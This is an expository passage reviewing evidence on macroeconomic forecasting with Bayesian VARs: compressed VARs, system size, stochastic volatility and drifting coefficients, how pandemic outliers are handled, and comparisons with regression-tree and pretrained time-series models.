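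The usual factor model also compresses the data, but it uses combinations that explain the predictors, whether or not they help predict the target. The random weights don't depend on the target either, but the averaging step favours combinations that explain it. Most of the computation consists of small regressions that can run in parallel.

Koop and colleagues tested the method on monthly US data from 1960 to 2014, using systems of 19, 46 and 129 variables. They forecast seven series, including industrial production, unemployment, consumer prices and interest rates, from July 1987 onwards. They compared the results with forecasts from a one-variable autoregression with one lag, two factor models and a Bayesian VAR with a conjugate Minnesota prior.

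The comparison covered three system sizes at six horizons, using one measure that combined the squared errors for the seven series. A compressed VAR was the most accurate method in 16 of the 18 cases, and in nine of those it beat the autoregression by a statistically significant margin. The method had two chances to come first in each case because two versions were tested, one of which also compressed the links between shocks. That version was usually the more accurate of the two.

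Compression had a less clear advantage in density forecasts. The compressed VARs significantly outperformed the autoregression at every size and horizon, but in the 129-variable system the ordinary Bayesian VAR tended to be slightly better. For the ten-year bond yield, models of every kind with 46 or 129 variables almost never had a lower MSFE than the autoregression, though the compressed VARs were only slightly worse.

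In the 2016 draft, Koop and colleagues say that compressed VARs forecast better than factor models and large VARs with shrinkage. In the abstract of the 2019 article, they say "as well or better", which fits the density results more closely. The method's main practical advantage may be speed, since it can handle systems too large for most simulation-based priors.

### When extra variables help

The example of a common state gives a sense of how much to expect. Suppose the state explains 20 per cent of the variation in next quarter's growth, but only 5 per cent of the variation in quarterly growth a year ahead. If the forecaster knew all the coefficients, the MSFE would fall as follows:

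| Change in the system | Next quarter | Four quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|
| From 3 series to 20 | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| From 20 series to 131 | 1.0% | 0.2% |

Estimation error can easily cancel a gain of 1 per cent, which would explain why Koop's small systems did relatively well four quarters ahead. Koop adds that parsimony is particularly valuable for direct forecasts at longer horizons.

Bańbura and colleagues nevertheless found large gains from adding variables at twelve months, partly because their forecast target differed from Koop's. They forecast the level of employment twelve months ahead, which depends on growth in all twelve months, including the first few, when extra variables are most informative. Koop's four-quarter forecast of output covers only growth in the fourth quarter.

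Later results suggest that adding variables to a well-specified small VAR often improves forecasts only modestly. Sznajderska and Haug (2023), in *Bayesian VARs of the U.S. economy before and during the pandemic*, found that a large Bayesian VAR forecast only slightly better than a small one. But Giannone and colleagues' forecasts kept improving up to 22 variables when the data determined the tightness of the prior.

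Adding variables can also make forecasts of the original targets worse. *Bayesian estimation of large dimensional time varying VARs using copulas* (2019) reports joint log scores for GDP, consumer prices and the federal funds rate. The ordinary four-lag VAR scored −183.1 with three variables, −184.2 with seven and −189.0 with twelve. A version that also included past shocks as predictors scored −180.5, −180.2 and −180.0. Going from three variables to twelve therefore lowered the ordinary VAR's score by about six points and raised the other version's by half a point, which is negligible over a whole test period. The paper nevertheless presents this as support for large VARs.

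Weak shrinkage is a common reason for such losses, and it can occur even with a prior designed for large systems. *Sophisticated and small versus simple and sizeable* (2017) compares systems of 3, 7 and 15 variables for the euro area, Britain and the United States, and notes that the Dirichlet-Laplace prior performed much worse when one of its settings made the shrinkage too weak.

Timeliness may be a better reason to add series than quantity. Business surveys and similar indicators appear before most official statistics, so they may improve early estimates of the current quarter even if they add little once the official figures are out. Bańbura and colleagues mention this possibility but don't test it, because their forecasts use data on every series up to the same month.

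## Does allowing volatility and coefficients to change improve forecasts?

Most of the VARs in the comparisons of system size had constant coefficients and constant shock volatility. American data don't fit this description well. The shocks to output, inflation, unemployment and interest rates became much smaller in the mid-1980s, at the start of the Great Moderation, and grew again in the recession that began in December 2007. Average inflation also changed a great deal between the 1970s and the 1990s.

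### Two kinds of change

A VAR with stochastic volatility keeps the coefficients fixed but gives each date its own shock covariance matrix:

yₜ = c + A₁yₜ₋₁ + … + Aₚyₜ₋ₚ + εₜ,  εₜ ~ N(0, Σₜ)

Σₜ = L Dₜ L′

ln dᵢₜ = ln dᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + νᵢₜ,  νᵢₜ ~ N(0, ωᵢ)

Dₜ is a diagonal matrix of variances dᵢₜ, and L is a fixed triangular matrix that links the shocks of different equations. As in Stock and Watson's inflation model, the logarithm of each variance follows a random walk, so the model forecasts that volatility will stay near its current level.

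For given coefficients, the point forecast does not depend on the variances, so stochastic volatility mainly affects the spread of the forecast density. Suppose shocks to growth had a standard deviation of 4 points in the first half of the sample and 2 in the second. A constant-variance model estimates about 3.2 for both halves, so its 70 per cent interval extends roughly 3.3 points on either side of the forecast. In the second half, that interval contains the outcome 90 per cent of the time.

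Allowing volatility to change also has a smaller, indirect effect on the point forecast, because the model gives turbulent quarters less weight when it estimates the coefficients. In this example, each quarter in the first half gets one-fourth the weight of each quarter in the second. If the predictors vary equally in both halves, this weighting reduces the variance of an estimated coefficient by 36 per cent.

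A VAR with drifting coefficients lets c and the Aᵢ change too, usually as the random walk βₜ₊₁ = βₜ + uₜ, where Q is the covariance matrix of uₜ. This changes the point forecast directly. Suppose inflation averaged 6 per cent in the first half of the sample and 2 per cent in the second. It is now 2 per cent, and half of any gap between inflation and its average closes within a year. A constant-coefficient model with an average of 4 per cent forecasts 3 per cent a year ahead, while a drifting-coefficient model whose average has fallen to 2 per cent forecasts 2 per cent.

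Allowing coefficients to change can lead to overfitting. Koop warns that without a tight prior on Q, the covariance matrix of the shocks to the coefficients, the estimated coefficients can vary widely and even produce explosive forecasts. Suppose a series has a coefficient of 0.8 on its own first lag. If the coefficient drifts with a standard deviation of 0.01 a quarter, there is almost no chance that it will be above one after ten years. If the standard deviation is 0.05, the chance is about 26 per cent.

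### Stochastic volatility in small systems

Clark (2009), in *Real-Time Density Forecasts from VARs with Stochastic Volatility*, tested whether allowing volatility to change improves forecasts of output growth, unemployment, inflation and the federal funds rate. The forecasts covered 1985 to the third quarter of 2008 and used the data available at the time. The main models measured unemployment, inflation and the interest rate as deviations from slow-moving trends, and had a prior on the long-run average of each variable. Clark estimated them with and without stochastic volatility.

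Without stochastic volatility, the forecast densities were much too wide. When the models were estimated on all past data, the 70 per cent intervals for one quarter ahead contained the outcome 84 to 95 per cent of the time, depending on the variable. With 20-year rolling windows, the range was 74 to 91 per cent, and adding stochastic volatility to those models lowered it to 71 to 79 per cent.

Stochastic volatility also improved the log scores. Clark's score is lower for better forecasts and, judging by its size, probably equals minus twice the log predictive likelihood. If so, stochastic volatility raised the joint log predictive likelihood of the four variables by 0.59 points per quarter at the shortest horizon, so the forecasts put about 1.8 times as much probability density on the actual outcome. The gain was 0.40 points two quarters ahead and 0.18 a year ahead, and the last was not statistically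 significant.

Clark also added stochastic volatility to one-variable autoregressions, which achieved most of this gain without a VAR. Their joint score came within about 0.13 points per quarter of the VAR's at the shortest horizon. The two kinds of model forecast individual variables about equally well.

Point forecasts improved too. The table shows how much stochastic volatility changed the MSFE of the VAR estimated on all past data:

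| Series | 1 quarter | 2 quarters | 1 year | 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output growth | −14% | −12% | −14% | −3% |
| Unemployment | −12% | −13% | −9% | +5% |
| Inflation | −3% | 0% | −9% | −15% |
| Federal funds rate | −30% | −27% | −16% | −7% |

These reductions are large for a change that should mainly affect the spread of the forecast distribution, but the VAR without stochastic volatility forecast poorly to begin with. Even with stochastic volatility, the VAR's MSFE for output growth one quarter ahead was 16 per cent higher than that of a one-variable autoregression with constant volatility.

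### Which kind of stochastic volatility?

The random walk in log variance is only one way to describe changing volatility. Clark and Ravazzolo (2012), in *The Macroeconomic Forecasting Performance of Autoregressive Models with Alternative Specifications of Time-Varying Volatility*, compared it with several others, using real-time data for the United States from 1985 to 2011 and for Britain from 1990 to 2010. One alternative was GARCH, a standard model in finance, in which this quarter's variance depends on last quarter's variance and last quarter's squared shock:

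hₜ = a₀ + a₁εₜ₋₁² + a₂hₜ₋₁

The others included shocks with fat tails, a log variance that returns to a fixed average, and drifting coefficients combined with stochastic volatility.

None of the other volatility specifications was consistently better than random-walk volatility. For American output growth one to four quarters ahead, the VAR with random-walk volatility had root mean squared errors 7 to 12 per cent lower than the constant-volatility VAR. With GARCH, the errors were 3 to 9 per cent higher than with constant volatility at horizons of up to eight quarters. Adding drifting coefficients to stochastic volatility improved some density forecasts and worsened others, and did not notably improve point forecasts.

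The financial crisis exposed a weakness of modelling the log variance as a random walk. Such a model projects recent volatility forward, so after twenty calm years its forecast densities were narrow when output collapsed. The effect was worst at long horizons. For American unemployment eight quarters ahead, random-walk stochastic volatility lowered the average log score by 0.71 points relative to constant volatility. The loss was only 0.12 points when the log variance instead returned to its average, with a coefficient of 0.9 on the previous quarter's value. With that coefficient, 43 per cent of the gap between the log variance and its average remains after eight quarters, so the densities are less narrow after a calm period.

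This protection reduced the gains in normal times. For British output growth eight quarters ahead, the random-walk version scored 0.22 points better than constant volatility before the crisis, while a version with a coefficient of 0.8 scored only 0.02 points better. Over the full period, including the crisis, the random-walk version scored 1.15 points worse than constant volatility and the other version scored 0.09 points worse.

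A few quarters dominate these averages. Clark and Ravazzolo examined the American one-quarter-ahead scores and found that the constant-volatility VAR was ahead for only a few quarters of the crisis. The model with time-varying volatility regained its lead once its volatility estimate had risen enough.

### Large systems and a corrected algorithm

Stochastic volatility is harder to add to a large VAR because estimation with a conjugate prior is fast only when every equation has the same predictors. To allow for changing volatility, the forecaster divides each equation by its own standard deviation at every date, so the predictors differ across equations. With 20 variables and 13 lags, the usual simulation then has to invert a matrix with 5,220 rows.

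Carriero, Clark and Marcellino (2019), in *Large Bayesian Vector Autoregressions with Stochastic Volatility and Non-Conjugate Priors*, drew the coefficients one equation at a time, so the amount of computation grows with the fourth power of the number of variables instead of the sixth. In a 20-variable system, this method requires 20 matrices with 261 rows each and was about 356 times faster than drawing all the coefficients together. Estimating a 125-variable VAR with 203,250 coefficients took just over seven hours.

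The original method contained an error, which Mark Bognanni pointed out. Consider two equations whose shocks are related:

ε₂ₜ = l ε₁ₜ + a separate shock

The first shock, ε₁ₜ, is the first variable minus its forecast, so it depends on the coefficients of the first equation. Those coefficients therefore also appear in the second equation, and data on the second variable can contain information about them. The original algorithm did not use this information. This omission would be harmless if the second equation had a flat prior, because its coefficients could then adjust to offset any change in the first equation's. With shrinkage they can't adjust freely, so the simulation draws from the wrong distribution.

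Carriero, Clark and Marcellino published a correction with Joshua Chan in 2022. The corrected algorithm draws each equation's coefficients using that equation and all the later ones. This takes more computation, but the amount still grows with the fourth power of the number of variables, so large systems remain feasible.

The forecasting results in the 2019 article come from the original algorithm. Carriero and colleagues compared monthly VARs with 3 and 20 variables, each with constant and with stochastic volatility, in 531 sets of forecasts that began in 1970. Both constant-volatility models gave poor density forecasts for industrial production, consumer prices and the federal funds rate. Stochastic volatility improved these forecasts greatly, and with it the 20-variable model consistently had better log scores than the 3-variable model. In the 20-variable model, stochastic volatility improved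 the density forecasts of nearly every series.

The 20-variable model with stochastic volatility also gave the best point forecasts at all horizons, except for inflation one to three months ahead. Its advantage over the same model with constant volatility tended to grow with the horizon. In Clark's results the advantage for output and the interest rate was larger at short horizons, so it is unclear at which horizons stochastic volatility generally helps point forecasts most.

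### Drifting coefficients and the inflation trend

The strongest evidence for drifting coefficients is in *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Structural Change* (D'Agostino, Gambetti and Giannone, 2009). Its main model is a two-lag VAR of inflation, unemployment and the three-month Treasury bill rate, in which both the coefficients and the volatility can change. The model's real-time forecasts, up to three years ahead, were compared with those from constant-coefficient VARs estimated on all past data or on the latest ten years.

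The table gives MSFEs relative to a naive forecast, which is the past year's average for inflation and no change for the other two variables. The first figure in each cell is for 1970 to 2007 and the second is for 1985 to 2007.

| Forecast | Constant VAR, all past data | Constant VAR, ten-year window | Changing coefficients and volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation, 1 year | 1.37, 2.22 | 1.22, 2.64 | 0.62, 0.91 |
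| Inflation, 3 years | 1.93, 3.47 | 1.60, 2.51 | 0.72, 0.52 |
| Unemployment, 1 year | 0.67, 0.97 | 0.91, 1.23 | 0.78, 0.88 |
| Unemployment, 3 years | 0.47, 0.35 | 0.85, 0.73 | 0.59, 0.50 |
| Treasury bill rate, 1 year | 0.96, 0.78 | 1.39, 1.20 | 0.92, 0.81 |
| Treasury bill rate, 3 years | 1.03, 0.70 | 1.32, 1.13 | 0.84, 0.61 |

Letting the parameters change over time improves inflation forecasts by a very large margin, even after 1985, when few models could beat the naive forecast. But a VAR with constant parameters, estimated on all past data, was clearly better at forecasting unemployment three years ahead. Its MSFE after 1985 was 30 per cent lower than the time-varying model's.

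D'Agostino and colleagues used a prior that allowed very little drift, and they discarded simulated coefficients that implied explosive forecasts. Keeping those coefficients raised the relative MSFE for the Treasury bill rate three years ahead from 0.84 to 1.21 over the full period. Allowing even less drift left average accuracy about the same, but made inflation forecasts somewhat worse and unemployment forecasts better.

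The changing model also had stochastic volatility, so these results don't show that drifting coefficients alone improved the forecasts. A VAR with constant coefficients and stochastic volatility would have given less weight to the turbulent 1970s, and so might have closed part of the gap. Clark and Ravazzolo included that model and found that letting its coefficients drift improved the forecasts little.

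A forecaster who has already removed the trend from inflation has less to gain from drifting coefficients. A VAR with constant coefficients estimated on data since 1948 forecasts that inflation will return to an average that includes the 1970s. Letting the intercept drift fixes this, but so does measuring inflation as a deviation from long-run survey expectations, as Clark did, or modelling the change in inflation.

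### Forgetting factors

Koop and Korobilis modelled the change in inflation, and their results allow a direct test of each kind of change in systems of 3, 7 and 25 variables. Estimating a drifting VAR normally requires tens of thousands of simulated draws, repeated at every forecast date. They replaced the simulation with a few formulas. Each quarter, the method has four steps:

1. Divide the covariance matrix of the coefficient estimates by the forgetting factor λ, as described earlier. At 0.99, this raises their variances by about 1 per cent.
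2. Forecast the next quarter with the current coefficients.
3. When the data arrive, adjust the coefficients in proportion to the forecast error, with larger adjustments for the more uncertain ones. This is the Kalman filter, a standard updating formula.
4. Update the shock covariance matrix as 0.96 times its old value plus 0.04 times the product of the latest forecast errors.

Suppose a model has one coefficient, estimated at 0.50 with a variance of 0.0100, and the predictor equals 2. Step 1 raises the variance to 0.0101, and step 2 gives a forecast of 1.0. If the outcome is 2.0 and the shock variance is 1, step 3 raises the coefficient to 0.519 and lowers its variance to 0.0097. The coefficient never fully settles when λ is below one, whereas with λ equal to one it would eventually settle because its variance would keep falling as data accumulated.

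With λ at 0.99, an observation from 40 quarters ago has 0.99⁴⁰, or 67 per cent, of the latest one's weight. The weights of all observations add up to at most 100 times the latest one's. The volatility estimate adapts much faster, since a factor of 0.96 halves the weight of a forecast error in about 17 quarters. If the estimated shock standard deviation is 2 and the latest error is 6, the estimated variance rises from 4 to 0.96 × 4 + 0.04 × 36 = 5.28, and the standard deviation rises to 2.3.

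Forecasters can use the same idea to choose the tightness of the prior and the size of the system. Koop and Korobilis ran 21 VARs, combining three sizes with seven settings for the tightness of the Minnesota prior. The prior standard deviation on the first lag ranged from 0.00001 to 0.32 across these settings. Each quarter, they updated the models' probabilities by the same rule as Gruber and Kastner's weights, scoring each model on output, inflation and the interest rate. They then forecast with the most probable model, so the tightness and the number of variables could change every quarter.

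The method mostly chose the three-variable system from 1990 to 2007 and the 25-variable system in more turbulent times. It also chose tighter priors for larger systems.

The Minnesota prior applies only to the coefficients at the start of the sample, so the filter gradually discounts the prior along with older data. If the data contain no information about a coefficient, its standard deviation after 200 quarters with λ at 0.99 is nearly three times its original value. A drifting VAR therefore needs a tighter initial prior to have as much shrinkage later in the sample, which may be one reason the grid includes such small values.

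### What drifting coefficients added

The forecasts ran from 1975 to the second quarter of 2010. The table compares one-quarter-ahead results with those of the full method, which switches between model sizes. The first three columns show MSFEs relative to the full method's, and the last shows the difference in the total joint log score.

| Model | Output | Change in inflation | Interest rate | Joint log score |
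|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 variables, drifting coefficients | 1.05 | 1.03 | 1.16 | −6.0 |
| 3 variables, changing volatility only | 1.04 | 1.02 | 1.19 | −6.2 |
| 3 variables, both constant | 1.09 | 1.05 | 1.25 | −47.4 |
| 7 variables, drifting coefficients | 1.10 | 1.08 | 1.20 | −23.2 |
| 7 variables, changing volatility only | 1.10 | 1.07 | 1.17 | −20.9 |
| 7 variables, both constant | 1.08 | 1.11 | 1.25 | −58.3 |
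| 25 variables, drifting coefficients | 1.02 | 1.01 | 1.05 | −16.1 |
| 25 variables, changing volatility only | 1.09 | 1.05 | 1.07 | −17.3 |
| 25 variables, both constant | 1.02 | 1.05 | 1.13 | −50.3 |

Letting volatility change raised the score by 33 to 41 points over 142 quarters, depending on the size of the system, or 0.23 to 0.29 points per quarter. The models with drifting coefficients, which also have changing volatility, scored between 2 points lower and 1 point higher than the models with changing volatility alone, a negligible difference.

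At longer horizons, constant coefficients did better still. Four quarters ahead, the 25-variable VAR with constant coefficients and changing volatility scored 8.5 points more than the full method, while the version with drifting coefficients scored 2.5 points less. Eight quarters ahead, all three sizes of VAR with constant coefficients and changing volatility scored 9 to 15 points more than the full method.

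Switching between VAR sizes helped one quarter ahead, where the full method beat every system of fixed size. Part of this gain may come from selecting models using only one-quarter-ahead scores. Koop and Korobilis note that the same switching would work with constant-coefficient VARs. That combination looks more promising at longer horizons, but they did not test it.

They also let λ vary between 0.96 and 1, with lower values after large forecast errors. It fell during recessions, oil shocks and stock market crashes and stayed high in calm years. The forecasts were about as accurate as with λ fixed at 0.99.

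### Rolling windows as a substitute

The simplest way to allow for change is to estimate an ordinary VAR on recent data only. A ten-year window weights the last 40 quarters equally and drops everything earlier, whereas a forgetting factor of 0.99 still gives the forty-first most recent quarter about two-thirds of the weight of the latest one.

The evidence depends largely on the length of the window. With 20-year windows, Clark found lower errors in most cases. In the VAR with constant volatility, the window reduced one-year-ahead MSFEs by 18 per cent for output growth and the federal funds rate, 15 per cent for unemployment and 6 per cent for inflation. Clark thought these gains were probably too small to be statistically significant. With stochastic volatility, the reductions were only about 10 per cent for output growth, the federal funds rate and unemployment, and inflation forecasts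 got slightly worse.

Ten-year estimation windows did worse. D'Agostino and colleagues found that they improved the constant VAR's inflation forecasts over the full period but worsened its forecasts of unemployment and the Treasury bill rate at every horizon. In Koop's forecasts of output growth one quarter ahead, switching from all past data to ten-year windows raised the MSFE by 37 per cent for the three-variable VAR without shrinkage but by only 4 per cent for the 20-variable VAR with a Minnesota prior; shrinkage thus prevented most of the damage.

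The federal funds rate was the exception in Carriero, Clark and Marcellino's 18-variable comparison. That result is a reason to try a window for a series with a known policy change, but not necessarily for the whole system.

Rolling windows are also a poor way to track volatility. In late 2008, a 20-year window covered almost only the Great Moderation, so it would have produced forecast densities far too narrow for 2009. A model with stochastic volatility can adjust within a few quarters.

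### The observations of 2020

The pandemic produced data far outside the range of the earlier sample. American GDP fell at an annual rate of around 30 per cent in the second quarter of 2020 and rose at a similar rate in the third. Least squares gives such observations a very large influence on the estimated coefficients because it squares the errors.

Suppose a forecaster has 200 quarters of growth data, with a standard deviation of 3 points and an estimated persistence of 0.3, and then observes four quarters in which growth is 8 points below average, 33 below, 31 above and 1 above, roughly as in 2020. The three new pairs of consecutive quarters lower the estimated persistence from 0.30 to −0.05 and raise the estimated standard deviation of the shocks by about 50 per cent. The forecaster would conclude from these four quarters that growth has no persistence and that the economy is permanently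 more volatile.

Ordinary stochastic volatility gives turbulent quarters little weight, so they distort the coefficient estimates less, but it can badly distort the forecast densities. Volatility is assumed to follow a random walk, so a jump in it is expected to last. Under Koop and Korobilis's updating rule, an error of 33 points raises the estimated standard deviation of a shock from 2 to about 7. Four years later it would still be about 5, even if all later errors were normal in size.

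One remedy is to leave the extreme months out of the estimation. In the example above, dropping the three pairs restores the persistence of 0.3 exactly. Frank Schorfheide and Dongho Song (2021) estimated the coefficients of a VAR with 11 monthly and quarterly series after excluding a few months of crisis data, and changed nothing else. The model forecast the second quarter of 2020 poorly, but its later forecasts were about as accurate as the median of the Survey of Professional Forecasters.

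Michele Lenza and Giorgio Primiceri (2022) kept the data but rescaled the shocks. In their monthly VAR, the shock at date t is sₜεₜ, where sₜ equals one before March 2020. March, April and May each have their own estimated value of sₜ, which then gradually returns to one at an estimated rate. An observation with sₜ = 10 gets 1 per cent of the usual weight. Giving all three pairs in the example that weight produces a persistence of 0.29, almost the same as dropping them.

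The two methods differ more in their density forecasts. Lenza and Primiceri concluded that dropping the pandemic observations may be acceptable for estimating coefficients but vastly understates the uncertainty of forecasts made soon afterwards. A model estimated without those observations produces forecasts based on shocks of normal size. If sₜ is 5 in May and the excess over one shrinks by 20 per cent a month, shocks are still 4.2 times their normal size in June and 1.3 times the following May.

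Their approach has two limitations. The forecaster must know when the extraordinary period began, and the same sₜ multiplies the shocks to every variable, although the pandemic affected employment far more than, say, bond yields.

Carriero, Clark, Marcellino and Elmar Mertens (2024) removed both restrictions by adding occasional outliers to stochastic volatility. The standard deviation of shock i becomes

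√dᵢₜ × oᵢₜ

where dᵢₜ follows the usual random walk in logarithms. The outlier term oᵢₜ normally equals one, but in any month it can jump to a value between 2 and 20 for one variable and then return to one. If the usual standard deviation is 3 points and the error is 33, the model can attribute the error to a one-off multiple of about 11 and leave the volatility forecast for the next month almost unchanged. Repeated large errors are harder to explain as one-off events, so they still raise dᵢₜ.

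Their density forecasts were much less sensitive to the pandemic than those from ordinary stochastic volatility, and the model fitted both the pandemic and earlier turbulent periods best. In historical forecasts it did at least as well as the ordinary version. This historical test is especially useful because all three remedies were designed in response to data their designers had already seen. The result suggests that protection against outliers does little harm to forecasts in normal times, which agrees with Clark and Ravazzolo's earlier finding that allowing for fat-tailed shocks did not consistently improve or worsen forecasts in data up to 2011.

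## How do Bayesian VARs compare with machine learning and pretrained forecasting models?

For given coefficients, a VAR is linear, so an extra point of inflation last quarter changes the growth forecast by the same amount in a boom as in a recession. Many machine-learning methods drop this restriction, and researchers who test them on macroeconomic data often use a Bayesian VAR as the benchmark.

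### Regression-tree VARs

A regression-tree VAR replaces each linear equation with a sum of many small decision trees. Each tree sorts past periods into groups using yes-or-no questions about lagged values, such as whether the ten-year bond yield was below the policy rate, and forecasts the same value for every period in a group. Suppose growth falls by 1 point when the bond yield drops below the policy rate, but otherwise hardly responds to the gap between them. A tree can capture this with one question. A linear VAR has to give a fall in the gap from 3 points to 2 the same effect as a fall from 0.5 to −0.5. The usual version of the tree model, Bayesian additive regression trees (BART), uses a prior to keep each tree small.

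Huber and Rossini (2020), in *Inference in Bayesian Additive Vector Autoregressive Tree Models*, combined Bayesian additive regression trees (BART) with stochastic volatility and obtained highly competitive forecasts of US interest rates at different maturities. Their prior made every lag of every variable equally likely to appear in a split. Lima, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Minnesota BART*, followed the Minnesota prior in giving longer lags less weight. The weight is inversely proportional to the square of the lag, so the fourth lag gets one sixteenth of the weight of the first.

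They tested this on 22 quarterly US series with 13 lags, forecasting from 2005 to 2019, against a small Minnesota-prior VAR with stochastic volatility. The trees' point forecasts improved relative to this benchmark as the horizon grew. The Minnesota version of the tree model gave better density forecasts of GDP growth than the linear VAR, but its point forecasts of GDP were less impressive. A variant that favoured a few predictors had the best density forecasts for the federal funds rate but less accurate point forecasts than the linear VAR. The trees also used more variables than the benchmark, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from nonlinearity.

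### Pretrained models on monthly data

Forecasters estimate a VAR's coefficients on the series they want to forecast, so a new dataset requires a new estimation. A pretrained model's developers estimate its parameters once, mainly on other data, using a large collection of series such as electricity use, road traffic and retail sales. The forecaster then supplies the history of a new series and gets a forecast without any estimation, which is called zero-shot forecasting. Most of these models are transformers, the type of neural network behind ChatGPT. In *Introducing BISTRO*, Koyuncu, Kwon and colleagues (2026) explain that a transformer recalculates the weights on past observations for every new input, while a VAR keeps them fixed. For example, if the transformer computes relevance scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three stretches of the input history, their weights are proportional to e², e¹ and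 e⁰, or 67, 24 and 9 per cent.

Andrea Carriero, Davide Pettenuzzo and Shubhranshu Shekhar compared six pretrained models with econometric ones in *Macroeconomic Forecasting with Large Language Models*, first circulated in 2024 and last revised in August 2026. Despite the title, the pretrained models learn from numerical series, not text. They used 120 monthly series from FRED-MD and forecast 1985 to 2019 at horizons of up to twelve months. The Bayesian VAR had six lags, constant volatility, a conjugate Minnesota prior and the two extra priors for data in levels, with the tightness of all three priors chosen by marginal likelihood.

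The table gives root mean squared errors divided by those of a one-variable autoregression with one lag, or AR(1). The median is over all 120 series, and the last column shows the result for each model's worst series. Squaring a figure gives a relative MSFE.

| Model | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | Worst series, 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian VAR | 0.983 | 0.970 | 0.991 | 0.999 | 1.158 |
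| Factor model | 0.965 | 0.980 | 0.992 | 0.999 | 1.103 |
| BART | 1.017 | 1.024 | 1.011 | 1.023 | 1.420 |
| Neural network, own past only | 0.988 | 0.991 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.910 |
| TimesFM (Google) | 1.014 | 0.980 | 0.990 | 1.001 | 1.482 |
| Moirai, large (Salesforce) | 0.999 | 0.978 | 0.991 | 1.001 | 1.436 |
| Chronos (Amazon) | 0.961 | 0.966 | 0.980 | 0.993 | 1.086 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.945 | 0.937 | 0.967 | 0.979 | 1.101 |

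The three pretrained models missing from the table (Lag-Llama, TTM and TimeGPT) did worse. Chronos-2, a newer release, had a median error about 4 per cent below the Bayesian VAR's at one month and 2 per cent below it at twelve. The paper concludes that econometric models are more reliable because pretrained ones occasionally produce absurd forecasts. That is true of Lag-Llama, whose error reached seven times the AR(1)'s for one series, but not of Chronos or Chronos-2, whose worst result for any series was better than the Bayesian VAR's worst at all four horizons.

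The ranking changes from one group of variables to another. The first figure in each cell is the median for one month ahead and the second is for twelve:

| Group | Bayesian VAR | Factor model | Chronos | TimesFM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output and income | 0.946, 0.999 | 0.953, 1.002 | 0.967, 0.998 | 1.011, 1.005 |
| Labour market | 0.954, 0.996 | 0.930, 0.994 | 0.909, 0.990 | 0.933, 0.990 |
| Prices | 0.998, 0.990 | 1.002, 0.990 | 1.016, 0.942 | 1.010, 0.972 |
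| Interest and exchange rates | 0.967, 1.009 | 1.001, 0.969 | 0.964, 0.998 | 1.165, 1.105 |
| Housing | 1.007, 0.862 | 0.938, 0.939 | 0.949, 0.886 | 0.917, 0.555 |

For the federal funds rate one month ahead, the Bayesian VAR had a ratio of 0.85 and TimesFM had 1.23. For payroll employment, the ratios were 0.92 for the VAR and 0.82 for TimesFM.

The paper also proposes combining the two approaches. A pretrained model forecasts the Bayesian VAR's next error from its past errors, and the forecaster adds this predicted error to the VAR's forecast. This lowered the one-month median from 0.983 to 0.973 with Moirai and 0.980 with TimesFM, but made almost no difference at twelve months. Chronos-2 on its own had a lower median than either combination at every horizon in the table.

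The proposed explanation for the gain is that the two kinds of model make nearly unrelated errors at short horizons. The evidence is a correlation of only 0.07 between the VAR's and TimesFM's error ratios across the 120 series, which shows that they do well on different series. The forecast errors themselves are probably much more correlated, because both models miss the unpredictable part of each outcome. For example, if that part has a variance of 1 and each forecast adds an independent error with a variance of 0.05, the correlation between the forecast errors is 0.95.

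### Training data that include the outcomes

TimesFM's best result was for housing starts twelve months ahead, where its root mean squared error was about half the AR(1)'s. It predicted the housing collapse of 2007–09 almost perfectly, but it came out in 2024 and its training data cover those years.

The main threat to a fair comparison is that a pretrained model may have been trained on data from the period being forecast. A researcher can end a VAR's estimation sample in December 2006, but a pretrained model's parameters still reflect whatever its training data contained about later years. The training data of Lag-Llama, Moirai and TTM include a large part of FRED-MD itself. Later data on other series can also help indirectly, since a recession affects electricity use and road traffic too. Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar (2026), in *MACROCAST*, call this problem temporal contamination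 and distinguish it from revision bias, which comes from training on revised data.

To gauge the advantage of training on the test period, the August 2026 comparison re-estimated the Bayesian VAR and the factor model on data up to December 2022 and scored them again over 1985 to 2019. Both now beat the AR(1) for most series and horizons, and did much better than Moirai and TimesFM. But the test probably gives the VAR a larger advantage than the pretrained models have. It fitted the VAR's 721 coefficients per equation to about 756 months of the same series it then scored. Without shrinkage, a regression of that size would explain about 95 per cent of the variation in pure noise. For a pretrained model, those series are a tiny part of billions of training observations.

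Leaving out only the test years still lets a model train on data from after the forecast date. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) built its model, BISTRO, by training Moirai further on 4,925 series from 63 economies. Koyuncu and colleagues trained it on data from 1984 to 2024, leaving out 1995, 2005, 2015 and the years from 2023 for testing. The forecasts for 1995 therefore came from a model trained on data that included 1996 to 2004. They compared BISTRO with an AR(1) and the original Moirai, but not with a Bayesian VAR. Another BIS article, *BISTRO*, reports that the model correctly predicted that the 2021 inflation surge would persist, while standard benchmarks predicted a return to the mean. If that exercise used the same training years, the model had already been trained on data from 2021 and 2022.

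*Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting using Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) applies pretrained models to New Zealand, but testing on another country helps only partly, because the models may have been trained on other countries' data that include the 2008 crisis and the pandemic. The cleanest test uses only outcomes published after the model's release. For a model released in late 2025, this test would have about a year of monthly data by the end of 2026.

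The remaining option is to train on simulated data. Chib and Tan (2025), in *Learning the Macroeconomic Language*, estimated a theory-based model of the economy on an early part of the data and used that model to generate millions of artificial datasets for training.

### MACROCAST

MACROCAST also relies on simulation, but uses mostly standard forecasting models to produce the training data. It has about one million parameters, compared with 120 million for Chronos-2. Its creators proceed as follows:

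1. They train the model once on about ten million artificial series with trends, cycles, sudden steps, spikes and other patterns. This stage uses no economic data.
2. For each monthly vintage of FRED-MD, they create 2,100 artificial histories of the whole dataset, each 400 months long. Minnesota-prior VARs with two lags generate 500 of them, factor models 300 and one-variable autoregressions 400. The other 900 consist of blocks of two to eight years, cut from that vintage and rejoined in random order.
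3. They train the model for another nine minutes on random extracts from these histories.
4. They supply the actual vintage and record the forecasts.

No step of the training uses later or revised figures. The design still involves some hindsight, because McCracken and Ng used the full sample to choose the codes for transforming each series, but this affects the competing models too.

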